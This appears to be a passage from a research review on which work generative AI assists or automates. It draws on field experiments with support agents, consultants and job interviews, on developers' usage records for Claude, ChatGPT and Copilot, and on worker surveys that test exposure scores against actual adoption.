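*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software to small American firms. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

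The company gave 1,636 agents access to the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare them with agents who did not have it yet. Agents with access solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the weakest fifth solved 36% more. The strongest fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Managers chose who got the assistant and when, but a small pilot with random assignment gave similar results.

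Customers' questions ranged from changing a password to deducting child support from an employee's wages. When a language model sorted the chats by topic, payroll and account access made up half of them. The AI assistant shortened these common chats by about 10%, chats on moderately rare topics (75th to 90th percentiles of rarity) by 14%, and chats on the rarest topics by 11%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much experience agents had with each topic and how much data the assistant had on it. Agents had plenty of practice with passwords, so advice added little. On the rarest topics, the assistant had few past chats to learn from, and where it had too few it made no suggestion. Among topics that were equally common across the company, the assistant cut chat time by 15% on those an agent had seen least and by 10% on those the agent had seen most.

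The gain was largest on fairly rare problems, but this may not count against the prediction, because it measures how much AI helps an agent, which depends on what the agent lacks. Automation depends on how often AI is right without an agent, and that was probably highest for passwords and payroll, where the assistant had the most examples. A firm could therefore find AI most helpful for wage deductions and still automate password changes first. The study didn't test this, because the assistant never answered a customer by itself. It also had no record of which individual chats ended in a solution, so it shows that agents finished rare problems faster but not whether they solved them as often.

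A rare question is not necessarily irregular. Deducting child support from wages rarely comes up, but it follows a set procedure that an agent can work through after finding the right document. The comparison therefore tests the effect of how often a task recurs, and it provides little evidence about cases that no procedure covers.

### Passing on the habits of the best agents

The developers gave extra weight to chats handled by top performers when they trained the assistant. If it learned their habits, weaker agents who used it should have started to write more like them, and they did. The similarity between weak and strong agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. A strong agent's own messages from before and after the assistant was introduced had a similarity of 0.67, so weaker agents closed about half of the gap to that benchmark. Brynjolfsson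 and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since a change in customers' questions would also change what agents write.

Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. When the assistant crashed, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, while agents who had mostly ignored it did not. Crashes were rare and the estimates are noisy, but the results suggest that agents learned from the assistant.

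Much of what the best agents do, such as judging when to ask one more question, is tacit. The study therefore weakens the claim that AI cannot do work that depends on tacit knowledge, at least where the work leaves a written record. It does not show that the company could do without its best agents, because they supply the examples the assistant learns from. If they start accepting suggestions instead of writing their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from.

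Assistance can also reduce the labour needed without automating anything. The researchers estimate that the company could handle the same number of problems in 12% fewer working hours.

### A more standardised service

Customer support at Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, is more standardised than at the software company. In early 2024 Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents to receive an AI assistant for four weeks. The agents dealt with returns, refunds and late deliveries, under company rules about what they could offer. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed about 2.56 million chats. The table compares their results with those from the software company.

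| | Business software | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Average chat | About 40 minutes, mostly spent on diagnosis | About 8 minutes, under set procedures |
| Change in chat length | −8.5% | −1.1% |
| Problems solved per chat | No significant change | No significant change in repeat contacts |
| Average customer rating | No significant change | Up 1.2% |
| Weakest fifth of agents | 36% more problems solved per hour | Rating up 0.81 on a five-point scale |
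| Strongest fifth of agents | Slightly lower ratings and resolution rates | Rating down 0.28, repeat contacts up 0.9 points |

At Alibaba, the assistant reduced the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9%, but this step takes only about 36 seconds, and agents may spend the rest of the chat contacting the seller or waiting for approval. The assistant couldn't offer customers anything that the rules did not allow. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and this share hardly changed. So the more standardised service gained less from assistance, although the two companies also used different tools and served different customers.

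Alibaba's customers first talked to a chatbot that offered solutions from a fixed list, and they reached an agent only if the chatbot failed. The company had therefore already automated the requests that suited the chatbot, and the experiment covered the rest. This division of work fits the prediction, but it was in place before the experiment started, so the results don't reflect it.

The decline among the strongest agents is harder to explain. They used the assistant in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% among the weakest. Agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found signs that top agents who used AI spent longer in other chats and kept the first customer waiting. The 9% increase in their total reply time is statistically significant, but the increase in time spent in other chats is only weakly significant.

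### Tasks with many good answers and tasks with one

Consultants' work varies much more from case to case. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after instruction in writing prompts.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The others advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the sales spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed.

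| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the shoe work, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Right brand recommended | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Time spent on the brand problem | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Graders' score for the coherence of the recommendation | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The researchers describe the shoe tasks as inside the frontier of AI's abilities and the brand problem as outside it. This frontier does not separate standardised from variable work. There is no standard way to invent a shoe, yet AI helped a great deal, probably because many different ideas would be acceptable. The brand problem had one right answer from a limited list, so it would be a simple task by Li and colleagues' measure, which counts the possible answers.

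The result therefore counts against using the number of possible answers to predict where AI will do well. It better fits the account of exceptions, because the right answer depended on facts that a quick reading would miss. A task with many acceptable results can suit AI even if no two cases are alike.

The researchers tested and revised the tasks beforehand until each was within or beyond GPT-4's abilities, as intended. The fall in correct answers therefore shows that AI can mislead skilled people, but not how often this happens in complex work. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current models may well solve the brand problem. Graders found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent although more of them were wrong, and this finding probably still applies. Mistakes in clear, confident prose are hard to catch, and instruction in prompting did not help the consultants catch them.

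### Job interviews that follow a guide

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what happens when AI takes over a whole stage of hiring, the job interview. A recruitment firm in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. It randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

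Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the workers hired from this group were no less productive.

Interviewing is only partly standardised. The firm gave recruiters and the AI the same guide, with required questions in a set order, and they used it with thousands of applicants. But answers varied, and the interviewer had to choose follow-up questions. Software with fixed rules would have struggled with this, so the result weakens the idea that varied inputs prevent automation. The guide and the volume of interviews still mattered, because the guide set out what the AI had to learn and the volume made the system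 worthwhile.

The human interviews also varied more than the guide would suggest. By the researchers' measure, 39% of recruiters' interviews were comprehensive, compared with 42% of the AI's. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that AI brings the largest gains where many people do the same task slightly differently, because those differences make the results harder to compare. On this view, automation can standardise work that a firm had standardised only in its written guidelines.

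Exceptions still occurred. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one led by a person. This is unsurprising, since they had conducted the human-led interviews themselves and were hearing the AI-led ones for the first time. The trial covered only one firm and one kind of job, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the trial ended.

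### Sending confident cases to AI and the rest to people

Instead of choosing between AI and people for a whole task, a firm can divide the cases. If AI decides a case alone, the expected harm is its error rate on such cases multiplied by the harm from an error. If a person decides, the cost is the person's time plus the harm from the person's own errors. Leaving out the cost of running the AI, it should decide when

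AI's error rate on such cases < (person's time / harm from an error) + person's error rate

Suppose an invoice takes a clerk ten minutes, a wrong payment takes ten hours to put right, and the clerk makes a mistake in 1% of cases. AI should handle every invoice where its chance of error is below 2.7% (10 / 600 + 0.01). If an error did a hundred times as much harm, the limit would fall to just over 1%, so AI would have to be almost as reliable as the clerk and the firm could hand over fewer cases.

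Agarwal and colleagues argue for giving each X-ray either to AI or to a radiologist, but their argument depends on radiologists continuing to misjudge how much weight the AI's predictions deserve. If training corrected that, it might become worthwhile for radiologists and AI to decide cases together.

In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the lung scans where it found no blood clot and on 84% of those where it found one. Scans without a clot are the closest to standard cases in this task, so they would be the natural ones to start with if the hospital system ever let AI decide any scans alone.

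A 3% disagreement rate is high when a missed clot can kill. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The AI may have improved, or radiologists may have learned when to trust it or stopped looking as hard. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

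In cases where the radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, neither found a clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, although treatment may have dissolved some of the clots in the meantime.

Workers are not very good at deciding which cases to leave to AI. Alibaba's weakest agents used the AI assistant's suggestion in 40.4% of chats where its diagnosis matched the category they finally recorded, and in 37.0% of chats where it didn't. For the strongest agents the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. To divide cases well between workers and AI, a firm therefore needs a system whose stated confidence is accurate, so that it is wrong in about one in 100 of the cases to which it assigns 99% confidence. The firm can test this on common cases, but it sees too few unusual cases to test it on those.

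### AI working alone

Another kind of test measures whether AI's output is good enough to use, with no worker involved in producing it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Li and colleagues' paper, had people with relevant work experience rate the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that involve text. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without edits.

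The title refers to two ways AI might improve. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a rising tide, they improve gradually at both short and long tasks. Earlier tests, mostly on software, had suggested a crashing wave, because success fell steeply as tasks got longer.

Mertens and colleagues found that newer models did better by about the same amount on tasks of every length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough to use, 50% at least matched an average worker and 27% were better than that. The researchers estimate from a fitted curve that the success rate is about 70% for a five-minute task and 54% for one that takes 24 hours.

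The researchers estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which would put success on such tasks at nearly 80% by now. They project 88% to 97% success on most of the tasks by 2030, and call this a fast scenario because progress may slow.

Success rates differ only modestly between fields and don't follow the usual ranking of how standardised the work is. Among tasks that involve text, they ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. If AI keeps improving on all kinds of text work at once, technical feasibility will have little effect on which tasks firms automate first. The order will depend more on volume, the cost of checking and the harm done by mistakes, which mostly still favour standardised work.

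But the test was not designed to measure variation within a task. The researchers used at most two examples of each task and kept only those that raters considered realistic and representative, which would tend to exclude odd cases. They also started with tasks on which GPT-4 had judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. So the results cover typical examples of work that already seemed suitable for language models. A 70% success rate is also far too low for automation if nobody knows which 30% to redo.

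Complete projects have been much harder for AI than single tasks. *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animation, product design and architecture. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. A client who needs a finished animation can't use one that is 90% complete. Agents have improved since, but the gap between this figure and the results on text tasks from the same year shows how much measured performance depends on what counts as a task.

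### Getting the same case right every time

Systems with the same average success rate can also differ in consistency. Suppose two systems each succeed on 60% of attempts. One always solves the same 60% of cases and fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any given case. Once a firm learns which cases the first system solves, it can automate them. It has to check all of the second system's work, because even easy cases fail 40% of the time.

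Researchers can tell such systems apart by giving them each case repeatedly. If a system succeeds with probability p on every case and its attempts are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. The second system would therefore succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of cases (0.6⁸), and the first on 60%.

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) used this measure to test AI agents that served simulated customers of a shop and an airline under written policies. GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved about 60% of the shop's cases on a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight repeated attempts. These scores are also out of date. The method still matters for the prediction, because a shop's returns policy is about as standardised as service work gets, and the agents could not apply it reliably. Ordinary software follows its rules every time, but a language model may not follow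 the written rules it is given.

### From a trial to a firm's decision

In all of these experiments, somebody had already chosen the task and built or bought a system for it. The tasks that firms are predicted to automate last are the least likely to have such a system, so they rarely appear in trials. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70% of experimental studies cover simple, well-defined tasks. They report productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, but these ranges are weak evidence about ambiguous work that depends on other people.

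The way firms introduced the tools is weak evidence of which tasks they would choose for AI. At the software company, two employees ran all the training sessions, and a contract limited how many agents could use the assistant. These limits and managers' scheduling determined who got AI and when, regardless of how standardised the questions were.

Most of the trials also don't test the choice that the prediction is about, which is whether to automate the work. The firm still pays a full wage to an agent who receives AI suggestions, and a 15% rise in output doesn't show whether it could manage without that agent. To find out, it would have to let AI answer some customers alone and count the mistakes, as the recruitment firm did with interviews.

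Firms may not wait for such evidence. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents on 20 February 2024, the day after its four-week trial ended. Managers may have followed the figures during the trial, but they still gave the tool to the strongest agents, whose customers had become less satisfied.

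## Records of what AI systems are used for

AI developers hold records of what millions of people use AI for, and since 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all studied them. Most of the records are chatbot conversations, which are evidence of AI use but not necessarily of automation. Anthropic has also studied the requests that firms' software sends to Claude through the API, the interface for building a model into other programs, and these are closer to evidence of automation.

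### How developers sort conversations into tasks

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had Claude match one million of its own conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to tasks in O*NET. O*NET has too many task statements to compare each conversation with all of them, so the researchers arranged the statements in a tree from broad groups down to single tasks. For each conversation, Claude chose a branch at each level until it reached the task that fitted best. To protect users' privacy, they kept only tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

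The records give each task's share of all conversations. Computing and mathematical work, most of it programming, accounted for 37% of them. About 36% of occupations showed some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% showed it in three quarters or more.

An occupation's share of conversations depends on its size as well as its adoption rate. If every piano tuner used Claude daily, piano tuning would still have a tiny share, because there are so few tuners. The matched task also doesn't identify the user's job. A question about nutrition matches a dietitian's task even if it comes from someone on a diet. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (January 2026) reports that Claude classified 46% of its conversations in November 2025 as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework.

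Claude also classified how people worked with it. Handa and colleagues counted a conversation as "automation" if the user handed over a task with little discussion, or only gave feedback until Claude finished it. They counted it as "augmentation" if the user worked on the task with Claude, asked it to explain something or had it check the user's own work. By this measure, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% were augmentation.

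"Delegation" would be a better name for the first group, because the records don't show what happens after the conversation ends, such as whether a clerk rewrites the email that Claude drafted.

The delegated share of conversations rose to 49% in August 2025 and fell back to 45% in November. Such small changes mean little, because when Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sorted the August conversations again with an older Claude model, the share was 45%.

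### Seven traits of the tasks people bring to Claude

Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, investigated which kinds of task people use AI for most. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each task in Anthropic's data from 1 to 10 on 35 criteria, five for each of seven traits: routine, cognitive demand, social intelligence, creativity, domain knowledge, complexity and decision making. The task shares in that data come from one million conversations. They give the figure as four million, which is the total for all of Handa and colleagues' analyses.

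The 5% of tasks with the most AI use, out of 3,514, accounted for 59% of all use. The tenth of tasks with the most use scored higher on cognitive demand, complexity, creativity and decision making, and lower on routine, than the tenth with the least.

The table gives the strongest rank correlations between single points and use. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated.

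| Rated point | Correlation with use |
|---|---|
| How far the task involves generating ideas | 0.173 |
| How much information it involves | 0.157 |
| How original the result should be | 0.151 |
| How often people repeat it in the same way | −0.131 |
| How predictable the outcome is | −0.135 |

All of these links are weak, and the strongest accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranking (0.173²). None of the five points on social intelligence had a significant link with use.

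The researchers then grouped the tasks by their scores on all seven traits.

| Group | Tasks | Routine score | Complexity score | Creativity score | Likely share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic problem solving | 2,100 (60%) | 3.4 | 8.4 | 6.4 | About 70% |
| Procedural and analytical work | 1,017 (29%) | 5.8 | 7.2 | 3.4 | About 25% |
| Standardised operational tasks | 397 (11%) | 7.1 | 4.3 | 1.5 | About 5% |

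The last column is a reconstruction. The paper reports that the average task in the top two groups accounts for 3.31% and 2.45% of use, respectively, which is impossible for thousands of tasks that share 100%. If both figures are a hundred times too large, the shares add up and agree with the paper's overall average of 0.028% per task. On that assumption, the average standardised task gets a little under half as much use as the average problem-solving task.

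Even that difference comes mostly from a few very popular tasks. In all three groups, the typical task gets much less use than its group's average, and the problem-solving group has more and larger outliers with high use. Most complex tasks also get little use.

### Problems with the seven-trait study

The routine score partly assumes which tasks AI will automate, because one of its five points is "susceptibility to automation". Another point, the need for supervision, has little to do with whether cases are alike. But the finding doesn't depend on these two points, since repetition and predictability are each linked to lower use.

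A language model did all the scoring from one-sentence task descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that its ratings may be biased. A description such as "prepare reports" also does not show how much the reports vary.

The tasks that fell below Anthropic's privacy threshold are a bigger problem, because they make up more than four fifths of O*NET. The study can therefore compare tasks with a lot of AI use to tasks with a little, but it can't show how these differ from tasks with almost none. Many of the missing tasks are physical, some routine and some not, so including them could strengthen or weaken the link with routine. Chance also affects the ranking of the remaining tasks, because about a quarter of them had no more than 30 or so conversations each.

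The data also leave out Anthropic's business customers on the API and on its Team and Enterprise plans, so a firm that had automated a standardised task through the API would not appear in them. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana suggest this omission as one reason for the low use in their standardised group. They also suggest that older software may already do the work, or that language models may not yet be worth the money for it.

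### What firms delegate through the API

Appel and colleagues studied one million API records from August 2025. They found delegation in 77% of them and collaboration in 12%, whereas chat was split almost evenly between the two. Delegation was the more common pattern for 97% of tasks in the API records, compared with 47% in chat. API use was also slightly more concentrated, as the most-used fifth of tasks accounted for about 90% of it, compared with 87% of chat use. Computing tasks made up 44% of API use, and office and administrative tasks about 10%.

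Part of the gap in delegation comes from the form of the records. Each API record contains one request and its response, with no link to earlier requests in the same exchange. A long conversation between a customer and a firm's Claude-based service chatbot may therefore look like a series of separate instructions. The records also do not show whether an employee checks the output, so the 77% figure does not measure how much work firms have fully automated.

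API customers pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes, so some tasks cost more than others. Firms use Claude more for the more expensive tasks. Computing tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but account for far more use. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost is associated with only 0.29% less use. Appel and colleagues conclude that firms care more about what the model can do, and what automating the task is worth, than about the price.

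This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' cost model, because the API price leaves out the engineers who connect the AI model to the firm's systems and the people who check its work. These may cost far more than the API, and the records contain no information about them.

Appel and colleagues also found that complex tasks need much more background information. Across tasks, inputs that are 1% longer go with outputs that are 0.38% longer. At that rate, twice as much output takes about six times as much input (2^(1/0.38) ≈ 6.2). Customers pay for every word they send, so they have a reason not to send more than the task needs.

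For software, most of the context a model needs is already in the program's files. A sales strategy for an important client also depends on what the account managers know and have never written down. Appel and colleagues therefore suggest that missing written context may limit the automation of complex work more than the model's ability does. This supports the part of the prediction about tacit knowledge, but only indirectly, because the records contain the tasks firms gave to Claude, not the ones they gave up on. Some models also handle long inputs badly, which could produce the same pattern.

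Supplying the context may mean changing how the firm works. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it.

### Success, task length and delegation since late 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic also began using Claude to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether Claude had succeeded at it. Anthropic compared these judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and regards them as reliable in direction but not exact.

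| November 2025 | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Use that was for work | 46% | 74% |
| Tasks handed over with little discussion | 32% | 64% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Successful results | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which half of results succeed | About 19 hours (extrapolated) | 3.5 hours |

Anthropic suggests that chat succeeds more often because users can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. In the API records, success fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. These rates do not measure Claude's ability, because people choose which tasks to give it and may avoid those they expect it to fail.

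Anthropic estimated the years of schooling needed to understand each request and found almost no link with the share of work people delegated, either in chat or through the API. This counts against complexity as a predictor, because if complexity held delegation back, people should delegate less of the work that takes more education. However, schooling is a poor measure of how much cases vary. Understanding a standard contract takes a legal education, while understanding a customer's complaint about a parcel does not, even though complaints may vary more.

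Success rates fit the prediction better. Anthropic used them to estimate how much of a worker's day Claude could do successfully, and data entry workers ranked near the top. Only two of their nine tasks appeared in the chat data, but one of them, copying data from documents into a system, takes up most of their time, and Claude usually does it successfully. Microbiologists scored lower than their task list would suggest, because Claude had been used for half of their tasks but not for the laboratory research that takes most of their time. These estimates measure technical feasibility, not whether anyone has automated the work.

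Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026) reports that delegation in the API records had "decreased sharply" by February 2026. This may be partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become a large part of API traffic. The ten most common tasks accounted for 33% of API use and 19% of chat use, which had become less concentrated since November. Two kinds of API workflow had at least doubled their share in three months. One finds and emails potential customers, and the other monitors financial markets and proposes trades.

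People who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less than newer users. Their success rate was also about 3 to 5 percentage points higher, even when Anthropic compared users doing the same task. This weighs against the idea that people will move from chat to automation as they gain experience. But early users may differ from later ones, and early users who had poor results may have stopped using Claude.

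### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, covers about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. According to the HBS AI Institute, language models sorted the messages and no researcher saw their content. National Review reports that 73% of the messages were unrelated to work. Writing made up about 40% of the work messages, and technical help, such as programming, made up about 10%. Programming is far more common in the Claude records, so the work that seems to attract AI depends partly on which company's customers the researchers study.

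A 2025 Microsoft paper by Tomlinson and colleagues, also called *Working with AI*, analyses 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Copilot, the company's chatbot. People most often wanted help with writing and gathering information. The researchers recorded the user's goal separately from what the AI did. If a clerk asks how to reconcile an account, the clerk's goal is to reconcile it, and the AI's activity is explaining. If the clerk uploads two lists of transactions and asks for the differences, the AI is doing the reconciling. Recording the two separately helps distinguish help from automation, though the records still don't show what the user did with the answer.

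Google's study of Gemini (Iscenko et al., 2026) can't be compared in the same way because its task-level data are not public.

### Conversations matched to the wrong task

The studies differ on which tasks people use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot data with their own survey, which asks US workers which of their tasks they use AI for. The correlation between any two of the four sources was at most 0.4. David Deming worked on both this study and the ChatGPT one.

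They attribute much of the disagreement to how the developers sort conversations. An O*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular occupation, so it is hard to choose the right task without knowing the user's job. The language models that do the sorting are given only the text, so they put many conversations under tasks with general names, such as "Edit written materials or documents". This task gets more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it. Lawyers and scientists also edit, but in O*NET their editing is part of drafting legal documents or writing up research. As a result, the ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, but only 22% in the survey.

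Misclassification probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The survey counts workers, while the developers count messages or conversations, and one programmer may produce dozens a day. Much of the chat data isn't about work. The survey also offers each worker only the ten most important tasks of their occupation, so it misses any use outside that list.

Anthropic's own figures support the criticism, however. According to its Economic Index report of June 2026, 23% of about 9,700 surveyed Claude users were managers, but only 4% of Claude sessions matched management tasks. Managers evidently use Claude for a lot of work that O*NET lists under other occupations.

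Such errors could produce part of the result in the seven-trait study. Suppose an accounts clerk asks Claude to reword a standard payment reminder. A model without information about the user's job may match the request to an editor's task of rewriting copy, which would score high on creativity and low on routine. If this happens often, the records understate how much people use AI for routine work, but the published data don't show how often it happens.

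The problem also affects research on employment. Bick and colleagues think measures of occupations' exposure based on chat data are probably inaccurate, and they name the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues among those that rely on such measures. They think chat records are better suited to measuring basic activities, such as writing, which was the most common activity in earlier rounds of their survey, as it is in the ChatGPT data.

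### Varied work in chat, specified work through the API

People bring varied work to chatbots, while firms mostly delegate tasks through the API. A likely explanation is that someone has to supply whatever the model doesn't know. A chat user can describe each case, notice mistakes and try again, so the cases don't need to be alike and nobody has to build a system first. A firm using the API has to write the instructions and collect the inputs in advance, then rely on them for every case. This is worth the effort when similar cases recur, as regular invoices do, and someone can define a good result beforehand.

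Several of Anthropic's findings fit this explanation. Compared with chat users, API customers hand over shorter tasks, and office work makes up nearly twice as large a share of what they delegate. They also leave the model fewer decisions, however complex the task. Delegation and autonomy are separate in Anthropic's data. Someone who asks for a French translation of a paragraph delegates the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide.

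Firms may choose these tasks because they can specify them in advance, but this is still an inference. None of the studies measured how much the cases within a task vary. The delegated share does not help to separate standardised tasks from variable ones within the API, because 97% of tasks there are mostly delegated. Chat users and API customers are also different people with different needs. A more direct test would be to rate the tasks in Anthropic's published API data for variability and see which ones firms delegate most.

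Programming is the use of AI that standardisation explains least well. Fixing software errors was the most common task in the API records in November 2025, making up one in ten records, even though every error is different. But the files are all in one place, and a programmer can often test a correction by running the program. Firms may therefore be choosing work that has written context and can be checked quickly, which is true of programming and often of standardised tasks.

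Newer products may also reduce the need to specify work in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had the least freedom to make its own decisions in calculations, translations and short answers, and the most in apps, games and presentations. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, users left it more decisions in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. The difference remained among sessions that used the same class of model.

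Blog posts are the clearest case of users delegating high-variability work, since no two posts are the same. In chat and Cowork, the typical conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session took a single instruction. The records don't show how much users changed the posts before publishing.

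## Surveys of workers and firms

Chat records leave out everyone who doesn't use AI. Surveys can include these people and record their occupations, so researchers don't have to guess them from conversations. Worker surveys measure AI use, while employer surveys come closer to measuring automation, although many record managers' expectations rather than what AI already does.

### Ten tasks for each worker

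Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers online in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents gave their job title and ticked which of their occupation's ten main tasks they do, and they ticked 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI at work then marked the tasks it regularly helps with. A task's adoption rate is the number of people who use AI for it divided by the number who do it.

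By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. Some of the highest and lowest rates over the four rounds were:

| | Highest use | Lowest use |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Computer and information research scientists, 87% | Animal caretakers, 5% |
| | Information security analysts, 85% | Receptionists and information clerks, 8% |
| | Computer programmers, 81% | Practical and vocational nurses, 10% |
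| Tasks | Reading documents for technical information, 61% | Driving trucks or other vehicles, 0% |
| | Preparing research reports, 61% | Arranging deliveries, 0% |
| | Analysing data for trends, 58% | Recording service or repair work, 0% |

Most of the work at the bottom is physical or face to face, which language models can't do. But arranging deliveries and recording repairs involve a lot of fairly standardised paperwork, the kind of work AI is forecast to take over first. A rate of zero doesn't prove that nobody uses AI for them, since some tasks had as few as 20 answers. If one worker in ten used AI for a task, a sample of 20 would contain no users about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

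Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In over 80% of occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks have a rate above 50%. Even in the occupations with the most users, different workers use AI for different parts of the job.

### How well exposure scores predict use

Exposure scores are forecasts of where AI could help, so they can be tested against actual use. Bick and colleagues did this with three versions of the score by Eloundou and colleagues and one score each by Felten and colleagues (2021), Webb (2020), and Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018). The table shows how much of the variation in adoption rates each score accounts for. A score that accounted for 100% would predict adoption rates exactly.

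| Score | What counts as exposed | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou, narrow | Work that a language model alone could speed up | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Eloundou, middle | The same, plus partial credit for work that needs extra software | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou, wide | The same, with full credit for work that needs extra software | 50% | 44% |
| Felten | Work that needs abilities AI has already shown | 53% | – |
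| Webb | Work that resembles inventions in patents | 23% | – |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Work that suits machine learning | 0.6% | – |

Bick and colleagues give the range as 5% to 53% across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks, which leaves out the 0.6% for the 2018 score. That score predates chatbots, so it describes a different technology. The scores of Eloundou and colleagues may also be becoming outdated. Bick and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that the same method gives notably different results when newer models do the rating.

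The scores are much worse at predicting what an individual worker does. A worker's occupation accounts for about 18% of the differences in who uses AI at work, and the best exposure score accounts for about 9%. A task accounts for about 11% of the differences in whether a worker uses AI on it, and the wide Eloundou score accounts for about 3%. Bick and colleagues found that the task and the person answering together account for 44%.

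If the task accounts for only 11% of the differences in use, standardisation can't account for more than that as a property of the task as O*NET describes it. However, the same task may be standardised at one firm and not at another, and the survey would record that as a difference between workers.

Surveys elsewhere also find more AI use in occupations that are more exposed to AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly conducted in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used AI at work. The share rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of occupations to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 52% of workers in Korea use generative AI for work, and that use is higher in more exposed occupations.

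### Clerks use AI less than predicted

Bick and colleagues fitted a line through the wide Eloundou scores and the adoption rates, then looked for the occupations furthest from it.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
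| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

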